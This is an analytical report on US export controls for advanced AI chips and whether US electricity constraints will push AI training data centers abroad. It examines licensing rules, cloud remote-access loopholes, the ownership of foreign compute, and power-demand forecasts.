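# US chip export controls when power shortages push AI training abroad

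## What the chip controls restrict and why electricity raises a doubt about them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies use to build and run systems such as ChatGPT. The main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Anyone who wants to sell such a chip to a Chinese buyer needs a license from BIS, and for most of the past four years BIS was very likely to refuse.

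Electricity matters to the chip controls because AI chips use so much of it. If the United States runs short of power, companies may build their next large data centers in other countries, where the chips may be easier for a Chinese company to rent, buy or steal.

### Chips, training and power

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying matrices and vectors, which a GPU spreads over many small units running in parallel. The American company Nvidia sells by far the most widely used GPUs for AI. Chinese makers such as Huawei had production capacity equal to about 5 percent of Nvidia's in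 2025, which is why a US license requirement can hurt Chinese AI developers.

Developers use the chips to train AI models and to run them. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can skip the training. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The capacity needed for training or inference is usually called compute, and people measure it in chips, operations or electrical power.

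According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the largest systems hold more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them tightly, with 72 to a cabinet in Nvidia's standard design. One such cabinet draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a late-2025 guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch expected companies to keep training each model at a single site for the next two years, while the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) expects clusters that span several data centers. The disagreement matters because a company that can split a training run between sites can draw on several smaller power supplies.

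None of this has to happen near the people who use the model. Epoch estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while the model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. So builders go where they can get power, which matters far more to them than most other considerations.

They also describe a data center by its power, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly what Seattle uses on average. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute equates a gigawatt with roughly 500,000 chips in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar rate of 4 to 5 million GPUs for ten gigawatts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pact*.

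Both figures are somewhat high for the newest chips. Epoch AI calculates that at peak a whole facility draws 2.44 watts for every watt that goes into the GPUs. It multiplies the GPU power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for networking and management machines, and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. Nvidia's GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts, so each one needs about 3.4 kilowatts, and a gigawatt can supply a little under 300,000 of them. Half a million is still usable as a round number if readers remember that it leaves no power for cooling.

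In total, Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through the end of 2025 at full tilt would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. New capacity, measured in computing power, was doubling every nine months as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. (Newer chips do more per watt, so the demand for electricity grows more slowly than that.)

### How a chip export control works

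US export law starts from the item. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and two entries on it matter most here: 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers and components that contain them. What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. So a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. If a chip can handle several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The strictest category, 3A090.a, begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip's performance is high enough relative to its area. Category 3A090.b covers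 somewhat weaker chips, and 3A090.c covers the fast memory beside them.

The thresholds have moved partly because sellers design around them. The first version, in 2022, covered only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise almost the same as the chips it could no longer sell there. BIS extended the controls to those chips a year later.

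Whether a listed chip needs a license depends on where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. A seller may need a license to export it from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a single country. BIS sets in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. Licenses are hardest to get for destinations in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

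Under the headquarters rule, the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, wherever the chips go. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a license just as its parent in Shanghai does. The Bureau of Industry and Security also uses end-use controls, which depend on what the items will be used for. An early one, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to items for supercomputers in China.

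Factories outside the United States make most of the world's AI chips, and the export controls would miss those chips without the foreign direct product rule. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Leading chip factories depend on American software and machinery, so the rules cover their AI chips.

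The foreign direct product rule treats a foreign-made chip it covers like one made in the United States. It does not by itself forbid a sale, but the seller has to make the usual checks on the item, destination, buyer and use. For advanced chips the rule applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that scope in its latest revision, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). US law therefore applies throughout an Nvidia chip's trip from Taiwan to Malaysia, even though the chip never enters the United States.

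These rules, however, mostly govern the delivery of chips, and a company can also use chips remotely without taking delivery of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the controls did not stop users in China from renting GPUs in foreign data centers this way, unless the users were themselves under sanctions.

### Four years of changes, and what they are for

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the two list entries and presumed denial for most sales to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) simplified the thresholds, extended the license requirement to many more countries and added the headquarters test to the standards for reviewing licenses. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce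 the rule. In January 2026 BIS made some sales to China possible again. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for chips going to five more countries and to data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

In January 2026, BIS substantially relaxed its controls on chips with a TPP below 21,000, a limit more than four times the ordinary threshold and high enough to include Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register, 2026). BIS now reviews license applications for these chips case by case. The seller has to certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that approving the H200 cut the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. But BIS still presumes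 denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, even though the policy is meant to keep chips out of China.

BIS has given a purpose for the controls each time, and the emphasis has shifted. In 2022 BIS wrote about China's military modernization: the design and testing of nuclear weapons, faster military decisions, intelligence work, and the surveillance of citizens. In 2023 BIS put more weight on AI models, which China could train on these chips and then use to improve weapons and surveillance systems. The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is aimed at computing power that could train or run advanced models for military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and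 disinformation. (Under an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". It means the same thing.)

BIS invoked a second aim, American technological leadership, in 2023 and again in January 2026. The two aims usually support the same policies, but they can conflict. A huge American-owned data center in the Persian Gulf adds to the American lead but puts hundreds of thousands of chips where US officials cannot easily inspect them.

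### The argument from electricity

The worry about power comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The controls work by keeping compute from rivals.
2. They rely on most training capacity being in the United States.
3. Scarce American electricity will move that capacity abroad.
4. Capacity abroad is harder to keep from rivals.
5. No available rule or technical check restores control at a bearable cost.

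Therefore the controls fail.

"Move" here means building future data centers abroad rather than relocating existing ones. The claim covers offshore compute in general, which is AI data center capacity outside the United States, whoever owns it.

Parts of this argument appeared on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the think tank RAND, said that most of the large systems for training and inference were in the United States. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described a shortage of data centers in the West so severe that people were converting anything they could into one. He said Malaysia alone had been adding around three gigawatts over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Lennart Heim of RAND pointed out that a company can build a data center anywhere and use it remotely. A shortage of data centers is not quite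 the same as a shortage of electricity, but IFP connects the two by arguing that builders everywhere face the same bottlenecks in chip supply, while the main technological barrier in the United States in particular is power.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The first is a claim about law, and the texts of the rules largely support it. How much the denial of chips actually slows China is a separate, factual question. The second premise combines a legal claim with a factual one. Data centers can be counted by location, but whether the controls rely on those locations depends on how BIS wrote the rules, and the foreign direct product rule already gives a reason to doubt that they do.

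The third premise is a forecast. It holds only if power is scarcer in the United States than in the places companies might go, if power, not money or chips, is holding them back, and if going abroad is better than moving to another state or building a private power plant. The scale of demand is also an obstacle. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5 percent of US generation but around 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Most countries could host a few large sites, but very few could host most of the industry.

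Premise 4 is also factual, but it covers several dangers. A Chinese company might rent the chips. Someone might divert them to a buyer or country that the license or the law does not allow. The country hosting the data center might make its own demands, and thieves might copy the model weights. The US government takes the first danger seriously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim of the November rule as stopping circumvention through data centers in third countries. Ownership probably matters as much as geography here, because a hyperscaler (one of the few companies, such as Microsoft or Amazon, that run very large cloud data centers) has much more to lose in the United States from breaking American law in Malaysia than a local firm with no American business does.

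The fifth premise is about policy, and measurement alone cannot settle it, because what counts as "bearable" depends on who carries the burden and how much a given amount of leakage matters.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion claims more than they support. They support "harder to keep from rivals", which is a matter of degree, but the conclusion says "fail", which sounds all or nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies build 30 GW of new capacity and put a tenth of it abroad, and a tenth of that ends up serving Chinese developers. That is only one percent of the total, which suggests the controls are working. But it is also 0.3 GW, or roughly 90,000 to 150,000 recent chips, which in one place would make a system about as large as the biggest that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes.

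## Do the controls assume that training happens in the United States?

The controls do not legally assume that training happens in the United States. License requirements still apply when an American-designed chip moves from one foreign country to another, and no rule in force requires anyone to train a model in the United States. But a chip that stays in the country needs no export license, whoever uses it, which makes sense only if compute on American soil is safe by default. So the second premise, that the controls rely on most training capacity being in the United States, is wrong about how the rules work but partly right in practice, because the license requirements have fewer chips to cover when more of them stay in the country.

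### Site, owner, operator and user

The location of a training run can mean the country where the chips sit, or the home country of the chips' owner, the site's operator or the developer using them. These can be four different countries. For example, a Singaporean fund can own chips at a Malaysian site run by an American cloud company, and a Chinese developer can train a model on them from Beijing.

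Destination license requirements depend on where the chips are located. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored these requirements for three of BIS's country lists (D:1, D:4 and the arms-embargo list, D:5) and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is on the D:4 list, which covers countries that raise missile technology concerns. In the five added countries, however, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without a license if the shipper reports them.

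The headquarters rule depends on the company the chips are for, usually their owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the rule covers "all destinations outside the United States". Exporters had reason to ask whether the requirement still applied, because BIS had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule and, after dropping that rule, took a year to state in writing that it did.

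The license requirement did not depend on who rented the chips until the November rule on foreign data centers that supply Chinese companies with a lot of compute. If a site takes on such customers after its chips have arrived, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, to get a license at that point. The operator's nationality hardly matters, so a French operator has the same duty as an Emirati one.

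The foreign direct product rule depends on none of these facts, so US jurisdiction survives any change of site, owner, operator or user.

### How renting fell outside the law

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking how export law applied to cloud computing, which was then a new business. It replied with an advisory opinion (BIS 2009) that shaped the treatment of AI chips more than a decade later. The opinion rests on the idea that an exporter sends something. A company that provides computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, so the export regulations do not cover the service. If the customer then takes the results abroad, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. The provider also does not have to ask about the customer's nationality, since the regulations do not cover the service.

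A second opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied the same logic to software that customers run on a server without downloading it. A foreign user sends data to a machine in the United States, which returns processed data. No software leaves the country, so BIS had no basis for requiring a license.

This was a sensible way to treat online software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting that industry grow quickly, and notes that BIS tied its opinions to particular facts and never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But once BIS began to restrict AI chips in 2022, the same logic meant that a Chinese company that could not buy 10,000 Nvidia chips could rent them. The first premise, that the controls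 keep compute from rivals, was therefore overstated for most of the period since, because Chinese companies could still rent much of the compute they could not buy.

The opinions did leave some limits on users. The 2009 opinion cited a separate rule that requires an American person or company to get a license for any service that it knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service will assist such work. But according to the 2008 letter to BIS, a cloud provider cannot see what its customers run. A provider in that position will seldom know enough for the rule to apply.

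At the time, BIS barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using computers exported under one license exception, either in person or over a network. In 2009 BIS decided that this bar did not apply to a cloud that spreads work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine had served which user. That reasoning is much weaker for AI training, where a single customer typically occupies thousands of identifiable chips for weeks.

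License conditions were another way to control who used the chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that, under the case-by-case licenses BIS now offers for some sales to China, exporters must require buyers to vet their own customers so that no unauthorized party gets remote access. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes a condition that applicants list their remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users whose ultimate parent is based there. But these conditions apply only to sales that need a license, and before November 2026 a Malaysian-owned data center could usually buy Nvidia chips without one.

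The November rule did not withdraw the old opinions. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule substantially narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. Renting out computing power is still not an export. BIS instead tied the license requirement to events that export law already covers: the delivery of the chips to the foreign data center, or a later transfer or change of use there.

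BIS may have been unable to require a license for remote use as such. Senator Dave McCormick, whom Latham & Watkins quote, argued that it had no authority to do so. His bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant that authority. The House passed its version 369 to 22 in January 2026, and in March the bill was pending in the Senate Banking Committee.

### Four cases

The difference between controlling a delivery and controlling a service produces some odd results. In the table, the same company owns and operates each site.

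| Case | Chips sit in | Owner and operator | User | Export license needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lab trains at its own site | UAE | American | American | Yes, because of the destination |
| Emirati company trains at its own site | UAE | Emirati | Emirati | Yes, because of the destination |
| Chinese company rents | Malaysia | Malaysian | Chinese | Yes, because of the destination and, for large volumes, the user |
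| Chinese company rents | Texas | American | Chinese | No |

The American lab in the UAE needs a license even though every company involved is American. It would not need one in Malaysia, where the exemption for US-headquartered companies applies. Once the chips are running in the UAE, export law still covers any resale or transfer, and Washington can give orders to the lab because it is an American company. But Washington loses the power to act on site, and its officials would need the Emirati government's consent to inspect the building.

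The Emirati company needs the same license for its chips, but the US government has fewer ways to influence the company afterwards. It can enforce the license conditions, which according to Morgan Lewis can include "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and it can refuse to license the next shipment. The company needs a further license to start selling large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese developers. Within those limits and the general bans on weapons and military uses, it can train any model it likes. China gains nothing from this as long as the company follows the terms. The effect on American technological leadership depends on whether leadership is defined as selling the chips or having them.

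In Malaysia, the law now applies to the Chinese tenant's compute, but mostly through the exporter and the site's Malaysian owner. The tenant receives no chips, so it has nothing to license. The exporter and owner need a license to bring chips into the country and another approval if they will supply Chinese companies above the size threshold. If an American hyperscaler owned the site, only the second requirement would apply. Below the threshold, the Chinese company can rent much as it did before.

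A company headquartered abroad can rent as many chips as it likes in Texas. The headquarters rule and the November rule apply only to exports or transfers abroad, and these chips never leave the country. Export law does treat some events inside the United States as exports. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in Houston can require a license, as Latham & Watkins explain, but letting that person's employer run a model on a chip there does not.

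*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that data centers in the United States supply about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The group attributes most of that to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American clouds by the end of 2026. Those chips would draw roughly 0.2 GW. The chip estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000, and some of the machines may serve TikTok's American business rather than Chinese AI labs. ByteDance still holds 19.9 percent of that business.

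The American share is small even though the law is most permissive in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that Rogelberg cites, suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. On this account, American territory deters some Chinese users for reasons that have little to do with export law.

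Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. This is close to true for a finished training run, because the customer leaves with the model weights either way. However, no American law can retrieve a chip from Shanghai, while BIS could restrict future rentals by regulation if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers items under US jurisdiction, including every chip in Texas.

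### Do the controls need the chips to be at home?

BIS can deny chips to China without keeping them in the United States, and it could hardly have designed the controls around keeping them there, since most of the chips are made in Taiwan. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of the assumptions behind American AI policy, identifies the supply of chips as the core of the strategy, because the United States can in theory decide how much compute every other country gets as long as it has a monopoly on the best chips. It has that power over a buyer in Brazil as well as one in Ohio. A data center with Chinese tenants would come under more export controls if it moved from Texas to Malaysia.

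When a chip leaves the United States, many other US laws no longer apply to it. In the United States, a court can order an operator to hand over records, an inspector can visit, and no foreign government can seize the machines. Abroad, the US government has to rely mostly on the export license and its conditions, and someone has to check that the buyer is complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) lists three things the chip controls assume officials can do: verify who uses a chip and for what after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from getting equivalent compute through the cloud. The controls themselves don't give officials any of these abilities.

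The most defensible version of the second premise is that the controls can work despite weak enforcement abroad as long as most of the chips are in the United States, even though they do not depend on training happening there. If a quarter of new capacity goes abroad instead of a tenth, BIS has two and a half times as much to monitor and may not get more staff. The amount of compute abroad therefore probably matters more than the American share, because foreign capacity, and with it the number of chips to check, can double while that share stays the same.

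The American lead in AI is a separate matter, and common measures of it plainly assume that American companies' computing capacity is in the United States. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, cite an estimate by the market research firm Synergy Research Group that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They also point out that earlier surveys, including *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare countries mainly by the capacity on their territory. By that count, an American lab that builds in Abu Dhabi adds to the Emirati total. If ten percentage points of world capacity moved from the United States to the Gulf, and American companies still owned, operated and used all of it, the American share would drop from 54 to 44 percent even though China had gained nothing.

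American law has come close to adopting this measure only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required American hyperscalers to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States. Rhodium Group infers that the rule's drafters wanted the country to remain the center of frontier training. They needed a new rule to secure a domestic majority, so the existing chip controls must not have depended on one.

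### Who operates the data centers abroad

A government can claim authority over what happens on its territory, and over its citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States can therefore regulate a foreign data center run by an American company, whatever chips it uses. The company could keep records of who uses the compute, check what customers report about their training runs, or refuse service on the US government's orders. Richardson and colleagues set out to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity outside the United States could be regulated this way.

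The researchers searched 193 countries for "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, and found 775, existing or planned, in 123 of them. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether it had any such projects. They then consulted the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, recorded 26 variables for each project, and reviewed the entries by hand. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided the cloud service there. Chip counts are public for few of the projects, so the researchers used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

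American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48 percent with Synergy's figure for capacity on American soil:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, Washington could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity through either territory or an American operator. (A claim is not yet control. The host government has a claim of its own, and the company has to cooperate.)

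The remaining 52 percent of the investment abroad had no American operator on record, so if the chip controls fail at those sites, Washington has no second means of control. For 36 of those 52 points, the researchers could not identify any operator. Host-country companies accounted for 11 points and Chinese companies for 5. If every unidentified operator turned out to be American, the American share of foreign investment would be 84 percent, and the worldwide total in the formula would rise from 76 to about 93 percent. That is unlikely, but American companies had about three-quarters of the investment whose operator the researchers could identify.

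Asking about "sovereign" projects probably turned up more state-backed ones and fewer of the ordinary data centers that Amazon or Microsoft build for their own clouds, which would make the study's estimate of the American share too low. Missing Chinese projects would make it too high, and the researchers warn that China's capacity is hard to see in public sources. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before most of today's AI computing power came online, although the planned projects in the dataset cover some of it.

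The study's definition of an operator also covers companies with very different amounts of control. Its list of American operators includes Microsoft, which runs a cloud and knows which customer has which machines, and Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to companies that bring their own equipment. Washington could order Equinix to lock a tenant out, but Equinix may not know who is using the tenant's chips over the network.

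Every AI project whose GPUs Richardson and colleagues could identify used American-designed chips. The chip controls could therefore apply at all of those sites, including the ones that no American company ran. If a power shortage leads Microsoft and Amazon to build abroad, Washington keeps its authority over both the chips and the operator, but if their customers turn to local operators instead, it keeps authority only over the chips.

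## Does electricity limit AI training in the United States?

Electricity limits how quickly companies can add computing capacity in the United States and where they can put it, but it does not yet limit how large a model an American company can train. The first half of the third premise, that American power is scarce, is therefore partly true.

A power shortage can mean that the country has too few power plants, or that the lines and substations in one area lack capacity even when plants elsewhere have electricity to spare. It can also mean that a utility can supply a site only years after the owner wants to switch on the chips. A company can get around a local shortage by building in another state, but it has a much better reason to leave the country if every state is short or every wait is long.

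### How much power data centers will need

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, forecasts data centers' electricity demand from equipment sales. It takes the number of servers and AI chips that companies buy, estimates how much electricity each machine uses in a year, and adds cooling. It estimates that data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity, and forecasts that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent. The 2030 figure is equivalent to an average draw of 74 GW.

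The forecast for 2030 ranges from 521 to 843 TWh, depending mostly on how heavily chips are used. The total rises by a fifth if chips that run finished models are used more heavily, and draw more power when idle, than the main forecast assumes. The laboratory also counts every custom AI chip, such as Google's, as if it were in the United States, although Google rents some out from sites in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so the forecast is probably somewhat too high. More importantly, Smith and colleagues estimate how much power data centers would use if they could get it, and don't model limits on grid power.

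*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, uses counts of construction projects to estimate that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, depending on how many projects companies finish. The middle case, 13 percent, includes everything under construction, three-quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. Counting chips and counting buildings produce similar estimates, which is reassuring, but both methods start from what companies intend to buy or build.

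In February 2026, EPRI wrote that AI accounted for only 15 to 25 percent of data center electricity, although it drives most of the growth. Estimates for AI alone have risen fast. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centers might pass 50 GW by 2030. In July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide for Epoch AI, put the figure at 100 GW if the trend continued. Epoch's figure of 30 GW for the end of 2025 covers AI chips worldwide.

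In the most alarming forecast, the bank Morgan Stanley expects US data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and to fall 70 GW short. Gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects at the data centers would reduce the gap to 33 GW, according to Liu (刘, 2026) in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a review for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 97 GW may roughly agree with the Berkeley forecast for 2028, which is 464 TWh, or an average of 53 GW. Data center owners typically request about twice the grid capacity they use on average, because they want backup and room for maintenance, and doubling 53 GW gives 106 GW. A shortfall in requested capacity is therefore much less serious than the same shortfall in electricity. If owners shared backup or accepted occasional cuts, part of the 33 GW shortfall would disappear without new power plants.

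### Is the country short of power plants?

RAND found plans for about 300 GW of new generating capacity by 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). Half would be on the grid and half would be behind-the-meter power, which a data center generates on its own site. RAND estimated a likely net gain of 82 GW after subtracting projects that will fail, old plants that will close and capacity that is unreliable at peak hours.

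Data centers will not get all of this. Smith and colleagues calculate that they will cause only a third of the growth in US electricity demand through 2030, if the national reliability body's forecasts for the rest of the growth are right. EPRI expects total demand to grow by 2 to 3.6 percent a year. On a 2024 base of roughly 4,100 TWh, that adds 59 to 110 GW of average demand by 2030, and RAND's 82 GW is in the middle of that range. Peak demand will probably rise at least as much as average demand. So the national margin looks thin, and a generation shortage by 2030 is possible, but these figures don't establish that one will occur.

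The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which uses data through early 2025, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity and finds "effectively no 'spare capacity'" nationally. US generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but CSIS finds that dependable capacity, which is what plants are likely to deliver when demand peaks, has been flat since 2010 and may have fallen. CSIS reaches this finding by applying the mid-Atlantic grid's planning percentages to the whole country. Planners there count 84 percent of a coal plant's capacity, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar, so replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

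That argument is strong for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year, but it applies much less to the other 8,000 or so hours, when plenty of power plants stand idle.

### Why place and time matter more

RAND expects most of the new grid supply to be in Texas. Other regions may gain very little or lose capacity as old plants close. Demand is also uneven. EPRI estimates that data centers already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity and could use 41 to 59 percent by 2030.

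The result is a long time to power, which is the time from a project's approval until its chips are running. CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Connecting to the grid is slow partly because engineers have to study how each large connection affects the rest of the grid, and partly because American utilities had little practice. Demand hardly grew for 25 years, the consultant Rob Gramlich points out in the Fortune article *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026).

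Data center delays are now common. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate found that about a third of the data centers due to open that year might open late or never (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). The reasons included limited power and a shortage of grid equipment. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune in November that she expected 50 to 60 percent of projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers count on.

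Training center developers have responded by building elsewhere in the country. CSIS notes that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data center capacity, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. So Virginia's seven-year wait is a poor measure of how long a company must wait to train a model in the United States.

### Local opposition after the 2026 midterms

Voters have begun to block data centers in some of these places. On November 3, 2026, they rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area. Much of the opposition is about cost. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers on four grids paid only 38 percent of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025.

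After the election, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is about four times the capacity of all data centers now running. Liu cites the tracking website Data Center Map, which lists 49 GW in operation, 70 GW under construction and 276 GW planned. Even without the 191 GW at risk, about 200 GW of that total would remain, more than the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect data centers to need in 2030.

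The subtraction is rough, since Orennia and Data Center Map may count different projects. Many of the remaining plans will never be built anyway. Even in its highest forecast, EPRI expects companies to finish only 30 percent of the projects in early planning. The effect of opposition depends on whether it stops speculative plans or ones with land, financing and a grid connection. The location is worrying in either case, because RAND expects most of the new grid power to be in Texas.

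Generating power on site does not always avoid political obstacles. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a permit for a gas pipeline that would have supplied a large data center. According to Liu, Oracle, the cloud company that planned to use the site, then warned the developer in September 2026 that it would delay payments if the project missed its 2028 opening. Some states, however, now require data centers to supply their own power, beginning with Delaware in August.

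### The case that power will not stop AI

Epoch AI's researchers have argued since 2025 that people exaggerate the power problem. Ostrovsky writes that the United States will "probably" increase its electricity production enough for AI. The main reason is that electricity costs little compared with the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay far more than the usual price for power.

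By a rough calculation, electricity could cost several times its usual price and still be worth buying to avoid a delay. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power for three months uses 2.2 TWh. That costs $330 million to $440 million at 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range of average US prices since 2000 after inflation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts the revenue lost to a three-month delay at about $10 billion.

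Companies are already paying extra to get power sooner. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. The research firm Cleanview found in early 2026 that a third of planned data centers would rely on behind-the-meter power, mostly from gas. CSIS warned in 2025 that a power plant with a new turbine ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030, but some buyers have found substitutes. Liu describes companies that turn engines from retired aircraft into generators, eight of which xAI has installed in Mississippi. An analyst at the energy research firm Rystad says data centers with these generators can be running in two years, and that buyers care more about speed than cost or efficiency.

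Solar panels and batteries can also help, but most battery systems run down after a few hours, and training continues through the night. Burning gas pollutes the local air, which gives neighbors another reason to object to new data centers. Nitrogen dioxide levels in parts of Memphis, for example, jumped after xAI installed gas turbines there.

A second argument is that the grid has spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build for the few hours of highest demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could free 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, at times when the grid is under stress. That is equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year. The 76 GW is more than twice the gap that Morgan Stanley expects to remain in 2028. Utilities could then connect new sites sooner if those sites agreed to make such cuts.

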